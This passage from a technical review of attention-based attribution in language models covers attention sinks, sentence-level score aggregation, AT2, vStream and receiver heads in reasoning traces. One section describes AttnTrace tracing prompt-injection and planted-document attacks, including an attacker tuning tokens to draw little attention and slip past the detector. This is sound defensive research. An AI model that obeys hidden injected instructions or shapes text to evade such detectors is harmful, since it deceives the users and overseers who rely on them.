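| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0% | 69.0% | 88.4% | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4% | 74.7% | 88.5% | 37.7% | 24.1% |

ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. In their sample sentences from Llama 3.2 1B, ALTI-Logit also gave a high score to the start token, which may have pushed some subjects out of the top two. The test counts this as a mistake, but Llama models do depend on the start token's value vector, so the high score may be right about the computation even though it doesn't help someone looking for words.

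*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied the methods to 60 failures by language models on realistic benchmarks. AttnLRP and CP-LRP performed about equally well when the experimenters changed the highest-scoring tokens. Both gave more weight than plain gradients to words that stated a constraint, such as "not allowed", and AttnLRP's scores were more concentrated.

None of these comparisons isolates the credit that passes through a delimiter. A direct test could use the stories about Carl and Jack, where patching has already measured how much of the sentiment reaches the answer through commas and periods. A faithful method should trace about that much credit through the punctuation back to words like "hates" and "loves".

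### Passing credit through generated sentences

A model that writes out its reasoning also passes information through its own text. Suppose a prompt contains "Tom has 3 keys" and "He buys 2 boxes of 4 keys". The model writes "The boxes hold 8 keys" and then "Tom has 11 keys". The answer may depend on the boxes only through the first sentence the model wrote, so a method that links the answer directly to the prompt can miss their influence.

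Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. They first use an existing attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or from the model. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence along all routes is

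$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}.$$

In the example, suppose the intermediate sentence, "The boxes hold 8 keys", depends 0.9 on the prompt's sentence about boxes and 0.1 on "Tom has 3 keys". Suppose also that the answer depends 0.7 on the intermediate sentence and 0.3 on "Tom has 3 keys". Direct attribution gives the sentence about boxes no credit. CAGE also counts influence through the intermediate sentence, so it gives the sentence about boxes 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and "Tom has 3 keys" 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

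Like rollout, this method multiplies along routes, but its routes run through written sentences instead of layers. It estimates the total effect from estimates of direct effects, assuming that effects multiply and add. Resampling measures the total effect without that assumption, but Walker and Ewetz did not compare the two methods.

They tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One data set consisted of math problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real sentences. Coverage is the share of real sentences that received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. The deletion test removes prompt sentences in order of their scores and tracks the probability of the original output, so a lower result is better. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with three of the five methods:

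| Attribution method | Coverage: direct | Coverage: CAGE | Deletion: direct | Deletion: CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a sentence, measure the drop in log-probability | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Replace a sentence, measure the KL divergence | 0.441 | 0.502 | 0.238 | 0.222 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.429 | 0.409 |

The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 40%, is for coverage. A method scores higher on coverage when it spreads credit evenly over the real sentences, even if the model relied on some much more than others. The deletion tests are better evidence of faithfulness. CAGE improved the result in every one, by an average of 16% on the math problems and 11% on two other data sets.

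The choice of attribution method mattered more than the graph. Attention combined with gradients did much worse with CAGE than either replacement method without it. Part of this gap may come from the test, which replaces sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, as those two methods do. The attention-based scores also begin as averages over every pair of tokens in two sentences, so any error caused by a sink is in the graph before CAGE does any multiplication.

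Rescaling the scores creates a problem similar to the one that produces sinks. Because each sentence's incoming scores must sum to 1, rescaling gives earlier sentences all the credit even for a sentence the model wrote from general knowledge. Walker and Ewetz found that without rescaling, the numbers could grow until one irrelevant sentence dominated. With attention and gradients on Qwen 3 8B, however, the deletion result was slightly better without rescaling (0.346 versus 0.351).

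## Should a sentence's score average all its tokens or use only the most attended ones?

Attention gives a separate number to each token, so anyone who wants to know which sentence mattered has to combine those numbers. Let $a_j$ be the attention weight that token $j$ receives from the text to be explained, averaged over heads. For a sentence $s$ with $n$ tokens and closing delimiter $d$, the main options are

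$$\text{sum} = \sum_{j \in s} a_j, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in s} a_j, \qquad \text{delimiter-only} = a_d, \qquad \text{top-}K = \frac{1}{\min(K,n)}\sum_{j \in T_K} a_j,$$

where $T_K$ contains the sentence's $K$ most attended tokens. A fifth option is to multiply each weight by the length of the token's value vector before adding, which gives $\sum_j a_j\|v_j\|$.

Suppose sentence A has 20 tokens. Its period receives a weight of 0.12 and the other 19 tokens receive 0.002 each. Sentence B has 5 tokens, and each receives 0.012. For the last row, suppose also that the value vector of A's period has length 0.05 and all the other value vectors have length 1.

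| Rule | Sentence A | Sentence B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0079 | 0.012 | B |
| Sum | 0.158 | 0.060 | A |
| Delimiter-only | 0.12 | 0.012 | A |
| Top-K with K = 5 | 0.0256 | 0.012 | A |
| Value-weighted sum | 0.044 | 0.060 | B |

The mean ranks B first because it divides the weight of A's period by 20. Top-K aggregation ranks A first when K is 11 or less and B first when K is 12 or more. The value-weighted sum would rank A first if the period's value vector were more than about 18% as long as the others. In LLaDA, sinks' value vectors were about 31% as long as those of other tokens, so A would stay first.

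Summing the token scores naturally corresponds to a removal test, since removing a sentence removes all its tokens at once. But the sum favors long sentences. A third sentence with 100 tokens at 0.002 each would have a sum of 0.200, higher than A's, although none of its tokens stands out. The mean avoids this and is common in practice. Walker and Ewetz average over every pair of tokens in two sentences, so the score of a 20-token sentence for a 30-token one is an average of 600 numbers, and a heavily attended period in the 20-token sentence accounts for only 30 of them.

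### Averaging only the top tokens

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) developed top-K aggregation in *AttnTrace* to find the passages responsible for a language model's suspicious output. An attacker can cause such output by hiding an instruction in text the model reads (prompt injection) or by planting false documents in a database it searches (knowledge corruption).

AttnTrace starts from a method that averages the attention from the output to each token over all layers, heads and output tokens, then takes the mean over all tokens in the passage. One problem it identifies is that only a few tokens in a passage receive much attention, and the small weights on the rest, which are mostly noise, dilute the mean. AttnTrace therefore averages only the attention on the five most attended tokens.

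The second problem is dispersion. If several passages could each have produced the output, they compete for attention and each gets less. AttnTrace draws 30 random subsets of the passages, each containing 40% of them, and runs the model on every subset. With fewer competitors present, a planted passage should get more attention. If $e(C_b, s)$ is the top-K score of passage $s$ in subset $C_b$, the final score is

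$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbb{1}[s \in C_b]\; e(C_b, s), \qquad B = 30.$$

This formula divides by the total number of subsets, not by the number that include the passage. A passage that happens to appear in 15 subsets therefore scores 25% higher than an equally attended one that appears in the expected 12.

The theory in the paper concerns dispersion only. Let $m$ tokens be able to produce the output, let $q$ be the query at the first output token, $d$ the length of a key, and $\lambda$ the largest variance of the $m$ keys in any direction. Wang and colleagues prove that the largest weight on any of these tokens satisfies

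$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\!\left(-\|q\|\sqrt{2m\lambda/d}\right)}.$$

If the keys are identical, $\lambda$ is zero and the bound is $1/m$, so ten such tokens can each get a weight of at most 0.1. But if the keys differ, the bound eventually rises as $m$ grows. With $\|q\|\sqrt{2\lambda/d} = 1$, it is 0.71 for 4 tokens and 0.996 for 100, which barely limits the weight. The proof therefore supports dispersion only among tokens with very similar keys. The experimental evidence is more direct. As Wang and colleagues added planted documents while holding the total length fixed, the largest weight on any planted token fell steadily.

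### How well AttnTrace finds planted texts

For the prompt-injection tests, Wang and colleagues inserted an instruction five times into texts of about 10,000 to 18,000 words and split the texts into 100-word passages. For knowledge corruption, they added five false documents per question to the database and had the system retrieve 50 texts. Each method ranked the passages by how responsible they were for the output, and the table shows what share of its top five were planted, with Llama-3.1-8B as the model. "Passage alone" scores a passage by the probability of the output when the model is given only that passage.

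| Data set | Plain averaging | Leave-one-out | Passage alone | AttnTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden instructions** | | | | |
| MuSiQue | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.72 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| QMSum | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **False documents** | | | | |
| NQ | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| MS-MARCO | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.89 |

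AttnTrace beat plain averaging in every comparison, including those with Qwen-2-7B. In that model's tests with hidden instructions, 57% to 68% of the passages that plain averaging identified were planted, compared with 93% to 94% for AttnTrace. AttnTrace took about 22 seconds per output on MuSiQue, compared with 2 seconds for plain averaging and 404 for TracLLM, the strongest earlier method based on removing text.

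Leave-one-out did poorly, so this test doesn't measure the effect of removing a single passage. If the text contains five copies of an instruction and one is removed, the model will usually obey the other four, so each copy has little influence by that standard. Wang and colleagues also tested removing passages as a group. In prompts with three planted instructions, removing the five passages AttnTrace had named cut the success rates of six kinds of attack from 57–86% to 1–3%, so those passages together did influence the output. Wang and colleagues don't report the same test for plain averaging, so it is unclear how much less effective removing the passages it named would have been.

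Attention-based tracing can also score well with weights from a model that didn't write the output. When Wang and colleagues used the attention weights of Llama-3.1-8B to trace outputs of GPT-5, 68% of the named passages were planted, compared with 69% for Llama's own outputs, and removing them cut the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Llama's attention evidently picks out texts that would lead many models to the same output. This is useful to an investigator, but it is little evidence of how GPT-5 distributed its own attention.

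An attacker would struggle to avoid detection by lowering the attention a hidden text receives. Wang and colleagues optimized 20 extra tokens to make the attack succeed while drawing little attention. They struggled to get the text's average weight below about three times that of clean texts, and AttnTrace still found it every time. An attacker who controls only the text has much less freedom than Wiegreffe and Pinter had in the 2019 debate, where they could train a model to change its attention while keeping its predictions.

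### How much the top tokens contribute, and whether they are delimiters

Most of AttnTrace's advantage over plain averaging probably comes from its use of passage subsets. On MuSiQue with five planted instructions, the full method raised precision from 0.77 with plain averaging to 0.99. On the same data, Wang and colleagues found that averaging the top K = 5 tokens instead of 100 improved precision by 10% and recall by 7%, but they used subsets of only 10% of the passages, and K mattered less with larger subsets. Values of K between 5 and 10 worked best, and performance gradually declined above that range.

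Top-K aggregation should also help less with sentences than with 100-word passages, because five tokens may be a quarter of a sentence or all of it. AttnTrace did work when Wang and colleagues split the text into sentences. It found 69% of the planted sentences, and 91% of the sentences it named were planted. But the researchers didn't vary K in that test.

Wang and colleagues write that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, "such as delimiter tokens like periods", and suspect that the model uses these to gather information about the sentence. Their example is a planted text about Alexander Kerensky, but they don't count how many of its top five tokens are delimiters. The text contains only two commas and two periods, so at least one of the five must be something else. AttnTrace's results therefore support using the most attended tokens, whatever they are, but don't show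 that delimiters alone would be enough.

One of their observations bears on whether a document's last token holds content. In a HotpotQA example, the keys at the final tokens of ten planted documents, which all supported the same false answer, formed a cluster in layer 5. If the final tokens had been pure sinks, their keys should have been almost the same after any document, planted or not. This is a single example, though, and similar wording in the planted documents could also explain the cluster.

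### Learning which heads to trust

All the rules so far average over heads, which mixes heads that retrieve relevant words with heads that park their attention on a sink. Cohen-Wang and colleagues address this with a method called Attribution with Attention (AT2). Within each head, it adds up the attention that a source receives, averages over the tokens of the output $Y$, and multiplies by a learned coefficient for that head:

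$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\; \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{i \in Y}\sum_{j \in s} \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell, h)}.$$

With equal coefficients, this is the sum rule averaged over heads. To learn better coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples. In each ablation, they masked every source with probability one half and recorded the probability of the original output. They then fitted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between these probabilities and the summed scores of the unmasked sources.

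The coefficients could determine whether sentence A or B ranks higher, which the formulas leave unsettled. Suppose the averages come from two heads. One gives A's period 0.24 and nothing to any other token in either sentence. The other gives 0.004 to each of A's remaining tokens and 0.024 to each of B's. If the ablations show that the first head's attention predicts nothing, its coefficient will be near zero and B will score higher, 0.120 to 0.076. If they show that both heads are equally informative, A will score higher. But each coefficient applies to a whole head, so AT2 can't separate periods that a head attends to for their content from periods that the same head attends to as sinks.

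Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with news articles and questions about documents, and on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B with its own reasoning traces. AT2 consistently predicted the effects of removal better than uniform averaging over heads, which did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. It was about as accurate as fitting a separate model to many ablations of each text. The heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but were scattered over all layers in the other two models. Choosing a single layer in advance would therefore not work in general.

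Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on single tokens, but it also worked well on sentences. This is possible because AT2 sums attention within each head, which makes a sentence's score the total of its tokens' scores. The result gives some support for summing within heads, although they didn't compare the sum with a mean.

Training AT2 takes the equivalent of 64,000 forward passes. Attributing a new text then takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the attention weights have to be recalculated. Methods that run new ablations for each text need at least 32 passes for similar accuracy, so AT2 uses less compute overall after about 2,000 texts. On HotpotQA, discarding passages with low AT2 scores improved the model's answers more than discarding those with low uniformly averaged attention.

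Wang and colleagues tested AT2 themselves. It found hidden instructions better than plain averaging did (0.87 against 0.77 on MuSiQue) but was worse at finding false documents (0.66 against 0.87 on NQ and 0.60 against 0.84 on MS-MARCO). Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful heads differ between tasks, but the aggregation rule could be another reason. The passages with hidden instructions were all about 100 words long, so a sum and a mean would rank them almost identically. If the false documents were shorter than the genuine ones around them, AT2's sum would have lowered their relative scores.

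AT2 also has two limits that no choice of coefficients can remove. It adds up separate effects, so it misses cases where two sentences matter only in combination. Also, attention at a position helps predict all the likely words there, not just the one the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model may attend to evidence for both.

### The same method for images

*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended learned head weights to vision-language models that write reasoning traces. Its method, vStream, uses a separate vision model to group image tokens into regions such as objects or blocks of text. For each head, it averages the attention from a reasoning step to a region over all pairs of tokens. It then combines these averages in a linear formula, with one weight per head, to predict how much masking the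 region would lower the step's log-probability. Kang and colleagues learned the weights from 32 random maskings of each of 2,000 examples, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU.

They report two measures of faithfulness. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of masking. The other measure is the drop in log-probability after masking the five regions with the highest scores. These are the averages over five kinds of task for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking:

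| Method | LDS | Drop in log-probability | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Attention, averaged equally over heads | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient with respect to the image | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Results for the other three models were very similar. Random scores reached an LDS of 0.31, perhaps because a sum of positive scores partly reflects how many regions remain, and the probability of the output tends to rise with that number. Uniformly averaged attention scored only 0.09 higher than random, while learned head weights scored 0.41 higher. Both used the same regions, so the gain comes mainly from weighting the heads.

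The weights also carried over between tasks better than AttnTrace's comparison with AT2 suggests. When Kang and colleagues trained the weights on one kind of task and tested them on another, the LDS was between 0.53 and 0.65, lower than when they trained and tested on the same kind of task but well above uniform averaging.

The tests do favor methods of this kind, because AT2 and vStream learn to predict the effects of random ablations and LDS measures how well they predict those effects. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) makes the same point about ContextCite, which fits a separate model to ablations of each text, and adds that measuring the drop after removing the top source similarly favors leave-one-out. The drops in the table are a partial check because vStream was not fitted to that measure, but they also come from masking.

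Neither study compares a sum with a mean. If a region of 10 tokens and one of 100 have the same average weight, vStream's means would give both the same predicted effect, while AT2's sums would give the larger region ten times as much. Which prediction is more accurate probably depends on whether information is spread over the region or concentrated in a few tokens.

### Leaving out sinks and punctuation

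A simpler remedy is to delete the sinks from the attention map before scoring. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, did this with NLLB-200, Meta's translation model. They translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo and recorded how much attention each source token received. Ordinary words received 9% to 17% of the attention, and punctuation received 2.5% to 3.4%. The end-of-sentence marker took most of the rest. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, words received 17% to 20%.

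Mutisya and Mugane then set the weights of markers, language tags and punctuation to zero and rescaled the others to sum to 1. This raised a similarity score from 36.7% to 70.7%, and they conclude that unfiltered attention underestimates the similarity between the contents of sentences by almost half. But their score is the cosine similarity between a sentence's average attention and a perfectly even distribution, so it measures how evenly the model spreads its attention, not whether it attends to the right words. Removing a dominant token will almost always raise it. If one of 22 tokens had 83% of the attention and the others shared the rest equally, filtering out that token would raise the score from 26% to 100%, although the other tokens' weights relative to each other would stay the same.

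The paper's figures are also inconsistent. In one passage, ordinary words receive 30% to 35% of attention, but in the main results they receive at most 17%. In another passage, language tags receive 40% to 45%, compared with at most 2% in the main results.

Rescaling can also make an attribution worse. Mutisya and Mugane rescale each head separately before averaging. Suppose one head gives 0.99 of its attention to the end marker and 0.01 to "key", while another gives 0.20 to the marker and 0.80 to "drawer". The plain averages are 0.005 for "key" and 0.40 for "drawer". After the marker is removed and each head is rescaled, both words get 0.50. If attending to a sink is how a head switches off, rescaling undoes this, and a head that contributed almost nothing counts as much as one that was fully active. Deleting the sinks without rescaling would avoid the problem.

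Mutisya and Mugane didn't test whether filtered attention better predicts the effect of removing source words. Because punctuation received so little attention in this model, their results also can't show whether a sentence's score should include its period.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have tested whether delimiter-only or mean aggregation better matches the effects of ablation. AttnTrace comes closest, but it combines delimiters with other heavily attended tokens and evaluates the result using planted texts.

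Researchers disagree about whether heavy attention to punctuation is informative. Wang and colleagues treat the most attended tokens as the informative ones. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, score whole sentences because this reduces "noise from attention spikes on punctuation and common tokens". Their method traces a statement in a long conversation back to the turns it came from, and it gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. Scoring this way dilutes a spike on one token across its sentence, but doesn't dilute a high-scoring sentence across its turn. Their benchmark doesn't resolve the disagreement, because its correct answers come from language models that annotated where each piece of information originated, not from removing parts of the conversation and checking whether the output changed.

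Dilution can also be a problem for methods that score training documents by their influence on a model. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), keeping only the top 10 tokens of each document and changing the loss function raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points on one benchmark. On another, with the new loss in both cases, using the top 10 tokens instead of all of them changed the result by at most six points in either direction. The paper suggests that the benefit depends on how widely the relevant information is spread within a document, and the same is probably true of sentences.

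Averaging a model's internal vectors can hide information, just as averaging attention weights can. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) averages these vectors over a whole turn of conversation, weighting every token equally. It cites Gurnee and Tegmark's (2023) finding that the vector at a period holds summary information about its sentence beyond what other positions hold, and leaves the consequences for averaging to future work.

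The best indirect evidence about delimiters comes from Tigges and colleagues, who replaced value vectors in the stories about Carl and Jack. Replacing only those at commas and periods had between a quarter and two thirds of the effect of replacing all of them, depending on the model. This favors rules that count both punctuation and other tokens, because a score that left out either would miss part of the influence. Summing within each head and learning the heads' weights from ablations currently has the best support for predicting the effect of removing a sentence. Top-K aggregation has support for a narrower purpose, finding a short decisive text inside a long passage.

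A direct test would take pairs of sentences like A and B, on which the rules disagree, and measure which sentence's removal lowers the probability of the output more. The test would have to account for the increase in the remaining attention weights when a sentence is masked. In a single head with the weights from the example, masking A would increase the other weights by 19% and masking B by only 6%, so A could seem more influential even if its period carried no information. Replacing each sentence with another of the same length and punctuation would largely avoid this problem, provided that the new period attracts about as much attention as the old one.

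## What does averaged attention show about the steps of a reasoning trace?

A reasoning trace can run to more than a hundred sentences, and a reader may want to know which of them the model relied on. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues looked for these sentences partly by averaging attention over all of a sentence's tokens. They found that some heads, which they named receiver heads, keep attending to the same few sentences long after the model has written them. Their average treats a period like any other token, so a single heavily attended period could by itself make a sentence stand out.

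### How to find a receiver head

Bogdan and colleagues took ten problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and analyzed one correct and one incorrect trace for each. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote all 20 traces. For each head, they averaged the attention weights over every pair of tokens in two sentences, then averaged the result over later sentences:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{|s_i|\,|s_j|}\sum_{p \in s_i}\sum_{q \in s_j}\alpha_{pq}, \qquad v_j = \operatorname*{mean}_{i > j+4} A_{ij}$$

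The second average leaves out the four sentences just after sentence $j$, because neighboring sentences tend to attend to each other anyway.

This gives each head one number per sentence. To find out whether a few sentences get most of the attention, they calculated the kurtosis of these numbers:

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar v)^4}{\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j (v_j - \bar v)^2\Big)^2}$$

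A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If a head attends to only one sentence out of 100, the kurtosis is 98, and if it divides its attention equally among ten of them, it is about 8. Bogdan and colleagues averaged each head's kurtosis over the traces and took the highest-scoring heads as receiver heads. There is no natural cutoff, and they used the top 16 heads to compare types of sentence, the top 32 in a case study and the top 64 to compare attention with causal measures.

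GPT-4o labeled each sentence by its function. Sentences that made a plan, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work received more attention from the receiver heads than sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation, even though calculations were the most common type (32.7%). The pattern was the same in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

### Agreement with causal measures

In the case study, the model calculates how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. Then it converts the number to decimal, gets 19, and attributes the difference to the leading zero, which doesn't count. The receiver heads attended strongly to sentences that open a new stage, such as "Let me compute each term:" and "Wait, let me check my calculations again." Sentence 13, which proposes the conversion to decimal, had the highest importance under resampling,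 but it isn't among the six sentences that Bogdan and colleagues list as examples of high attention.

To compare the measures over all 20 traces, they estimated each sentence's effect on later sentences. They resampled the sentence and measured how much this changed the probability that something similar in meaning to a given later sentence would appear. In one trace, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. They then averaged the sizes of each sentence's effects, again leaving out the four nearest sentences.

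The rank correlation between this average and the attention from receiver heads was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.30. It was positive in 18 of the 20 traces. The correlation with the effects of attention masking was 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28). If both scores were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.22 would mean that attention and resampling put a random pair of sentences in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

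Noise in the resampling estimates, which become unreliable when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning from the original, explains some of the disagreement. But the two measures also disagree about self-checking sentences as a group, which received a lot of attention even though resampling them had relatively little effect on the final answer. Bogdan and colleagues recommend the attention score mainly because it takes little compute. It can help choose sentences for a test that takes more compute, but it is a weak guide to the importance of any particular sentence.

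They also removed the receiver heads to see whether the model needed them. As a control, they instead removed the same number of other heads from each layer. The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems that it normally solved between 10% and 90% of the time.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
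| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The 9.6-point gap at 512 heads is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but 512 is more than a quarter of the model's 1,920 heads, too many to be a small set of specialists. Removing the control heads instead caused most of the same damage. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were in the top 512, so the two groups had to overlap.

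Removing a head also removes its attention to nearby sentences, which the kurtosis doesn't measure. Suppose a head copies digits from the line before and attends to some distant period when it has nothing to copy. It would count as a receiver head, and removing it would ruin the model's arithmetic, but losing its attention to the period would not be the cause. The experiment therefore shows that heads with high kurtosis are somewhat more useful than others, but not that their attention to distant sentences makes them useful.

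Head ablation can also mislead if a head's output is removed at the wrong point. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared removing the output before the matrix that combines all heads, which isolates the head, with removing it afterward, which does not because the heads are already mixed. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects of the two methods were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.057.

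### Position and sentence length

A sentence's position affects its score whatever it says. Suppose a head attends equally to all earlier tokens. A token at position $n$ then gives each of them a weight of about $1/n$, and in a trace of $N$ tokens, a sentence at position $t$ gets an average of roughly

$$\frac{\ln(N/t)}{N-t}.$$

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the current token and all earlier ones. In a trace of 4,000 tokens, the token at position 100 receives an average attention weight of 0.00095 from the tokens after it, and the token at position 3,000 receives 0.00029. A sentence near position 100 therefore scores more than three times as high as one near position 3,000, even though the head weights all available tokens equally at each step.

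Bogdan and colleagues describe this dilution and an opposite effect, which arises because tokens attend more to recent text and a late sentence is never far from the sentences that follow it. They see no reason for the two effects to cancel. Their exploratory checks found no sign that position invalidated their results, so they made no correction beyond leaving out the four nearest sentences. Position may especially distort the correlations of 0.22 and 0.19, because a sentence's measured effect on later text could also depend on where the sentence appears.

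Length may matter as well, since the average divides by the number of tokens. "Let me check that." has five tokens, while "419,424+6=419,430." has about 18 because Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits. If a head attended equally to the two closing periods and to nothing else, the first sentence would score 3.6 times as high as the second. A head that responds only to punctuation could therefore give short remarks about planning and checking higher scores than calculations. In the case study, the heavily attended sentences include "That seems correct.", which has four tokens, but also one of more than 30 words, so length can't explain all of the results.

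### Could sinks look like receiver heads?

Nobody appears to have tested whether receiver heads attend to delimiters. Averaging over tokens leaves this possible, because a head focused on the periods of a few sentences would have the same high kurtosis as a head that spreads the same amount of attention over those sentences' words.

Kurtosis also doesn't measure how much attention the trace receives in total. Suppose a head gives 0.99 of its attention to the start token, which normally belongs to the prompt, and 0.01 to one period in a trace of 100 sentences. Its kurtosis is 98, the same as if it had given all its attention to that period's sentence. A head that gives the trace almost no attention can therefore rank among the strongest receiver heads.

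Some differences between the models fit this explanation. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, receiver heads are more common in later layers, and the model's secondary sinks form at layer 22 of 48. R1-Distill-Llama-8B shows no such trend in its receiver heads, and the survey of secondary sinks found none in Llama 3.1, the model that R1-Distill-Llama-8B is based on. Two secondary sinks in separate sentences of a 100-sentence trace would be enough to give a head a kurtosis of 48.

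But secondary sinks can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model has receiver heads too, and they attend more to the same types of sentence. Secondary sinks are also rare in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, at about 2.5 per trace in one sample, while the case study lists six heavily attended sentences in a single trace.

Sinks also don't easily explain the difference between the reasoning model and its base model. Bogdan and colleagues ran the same traces through the base version of Qwen-14B and found that the most attended sentences received about 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. Reasoning training could produce this difference by strengthening secondary sinks, but R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had slightly fewer secondary sinks than the general model of its size. The Llama pair showed no difference, and Bogdan and colleagues call their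 conclusion somewhat tenuous.

A head can also attend strongly to delimiters that aren't sinks in this narrow sense. Paragraph breaks are common in reasoning traces, and the model often starts a new paragraph when it changes its approach. A head that attended only to paragraph breaks might therefore pick out sentences beginning with "Wait" or "Alternatively". The way the researcher splits the text would determine whether the break counts toward the sentence before it or the one after it.

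Bogdan and colleagues, replying to a reader's question, said that tokens in the same sentence tended to receive more similar attention from later text than tokens in different sentences. This counts against the delimiter explanation, because if only the period drew attention, it should receive much more than the words beside it. However, they had no formal results, and the similarity could arise because tokens in the same sentence are close together in the trace. In that case, attention could still peak sharply at the period in the few heads that matter here.

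Evidence from other experiments is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that the markers they added after sentences drew much more attention than the average token in the sentence, and a mean over tokens would hide such a peak. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that function tokens, which give a text its grammatical structure, are useful to a query only within about 64 tokens. More distant ones still receive attention but contribute nothing useful to the query. Receiver heads are defined entirely by distant attention, so their attention to periods could also contribute nothing useful. However, the finding comes from a different model and isn't specific to punctuation.

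However, *Word Salad Chopper* (2025) trained a classifier to recognize useless repetition from the model's representation of the paragraph break after each chunk of a trace. Chunks 209 and 255 had almost the same wording but received scores of about $10^{-10}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$. Both scores are close to zero, so the classifier would make the same decision, but the representations clearly differed. Paragraph breaks can therefore carry information about their context, and a head that attends to them may be reading that information.

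A token-level check on the published traces would be easy to run. For each receiver head, one could measure how much of the attention to a sentence falls on its closing punctuation and line breaks, then recalculate the kurtosis without those tokens. If the same heads still stood out, they would be attending to words, and the sink explanation would fail. If the kurtosis dropped sharply, the heads would be attending to delimiters, which could be either sinks or tokens where the model has gathered information from the sentence. The check should also report how much attention each head gives to the trace as a whole, so that heads attending mostly to the start token aren't mistaken for receiver heads.

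### Replications and related heads

Other researchers have found receiver heads in more models, though mostly with the same averaged scores. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) looked for them in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Before calculating kurtosis, it subtracted the average profile of all heads from each head's scores, which should remove any preference for early or late sentences that the heads share. With 3 subtracted from the kurtosis so that a normal distribution scores 0, the median head scored 7.5 and the 95th percentile was 23.2. A head would score about 7.5 if it divided its attention equally among 8% of the sentences, and about 23.2 if it did so among 3.5%. Attention to a small share of the sentences is normal in this model, and receiver heads seem to be the extreme end of that tendency.

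In that study, calculations were the most common type among each trace's ten most attended sentences. This doesn't necessarily contradict Bogdan and colleagues, because the study reports each type's share of the top ten, while they compared the attention an average sentence of each type receives. If a third of all sentences are calculations, many will reach the top ten even if the heads don't favor them. The study also labeled sentences by keywords and counted every sentence without a keyword as a calculation.

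The method in *Hiding in Plain Sight* is meant to stop people from training a smaller model on another model's traces. Deleting the sentences it selected made the traces worse training material on math problems, at least for some of the smaller models, and did more harm than deleting random sentences. It had no such effect on a set of general knowledge questions. The method chose sentences by type first and used attention only to rank sentences of the same type, so its success is weak evidence about the attention scores. The test also measures how useful a sentence is to a model trained on the text, which may differ from the sentence's influence on the model that wrote it.

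*Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026), an informal replication, compared Qwen3-4B-Thinking with Gemma-3-4B-IT, which isn't a reasoning model, on 100 solutions to school math problems. It defined receiver heads as the top 1% in each model, so both were certain to have some. These heads were in late layers in Qwen and mostly in early layers in Gemma. Training for reasoning might explain the difference, but so might the model family, since the late-layer trend had already appeared in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and not in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The replication also didn't match the two models' traces for length.

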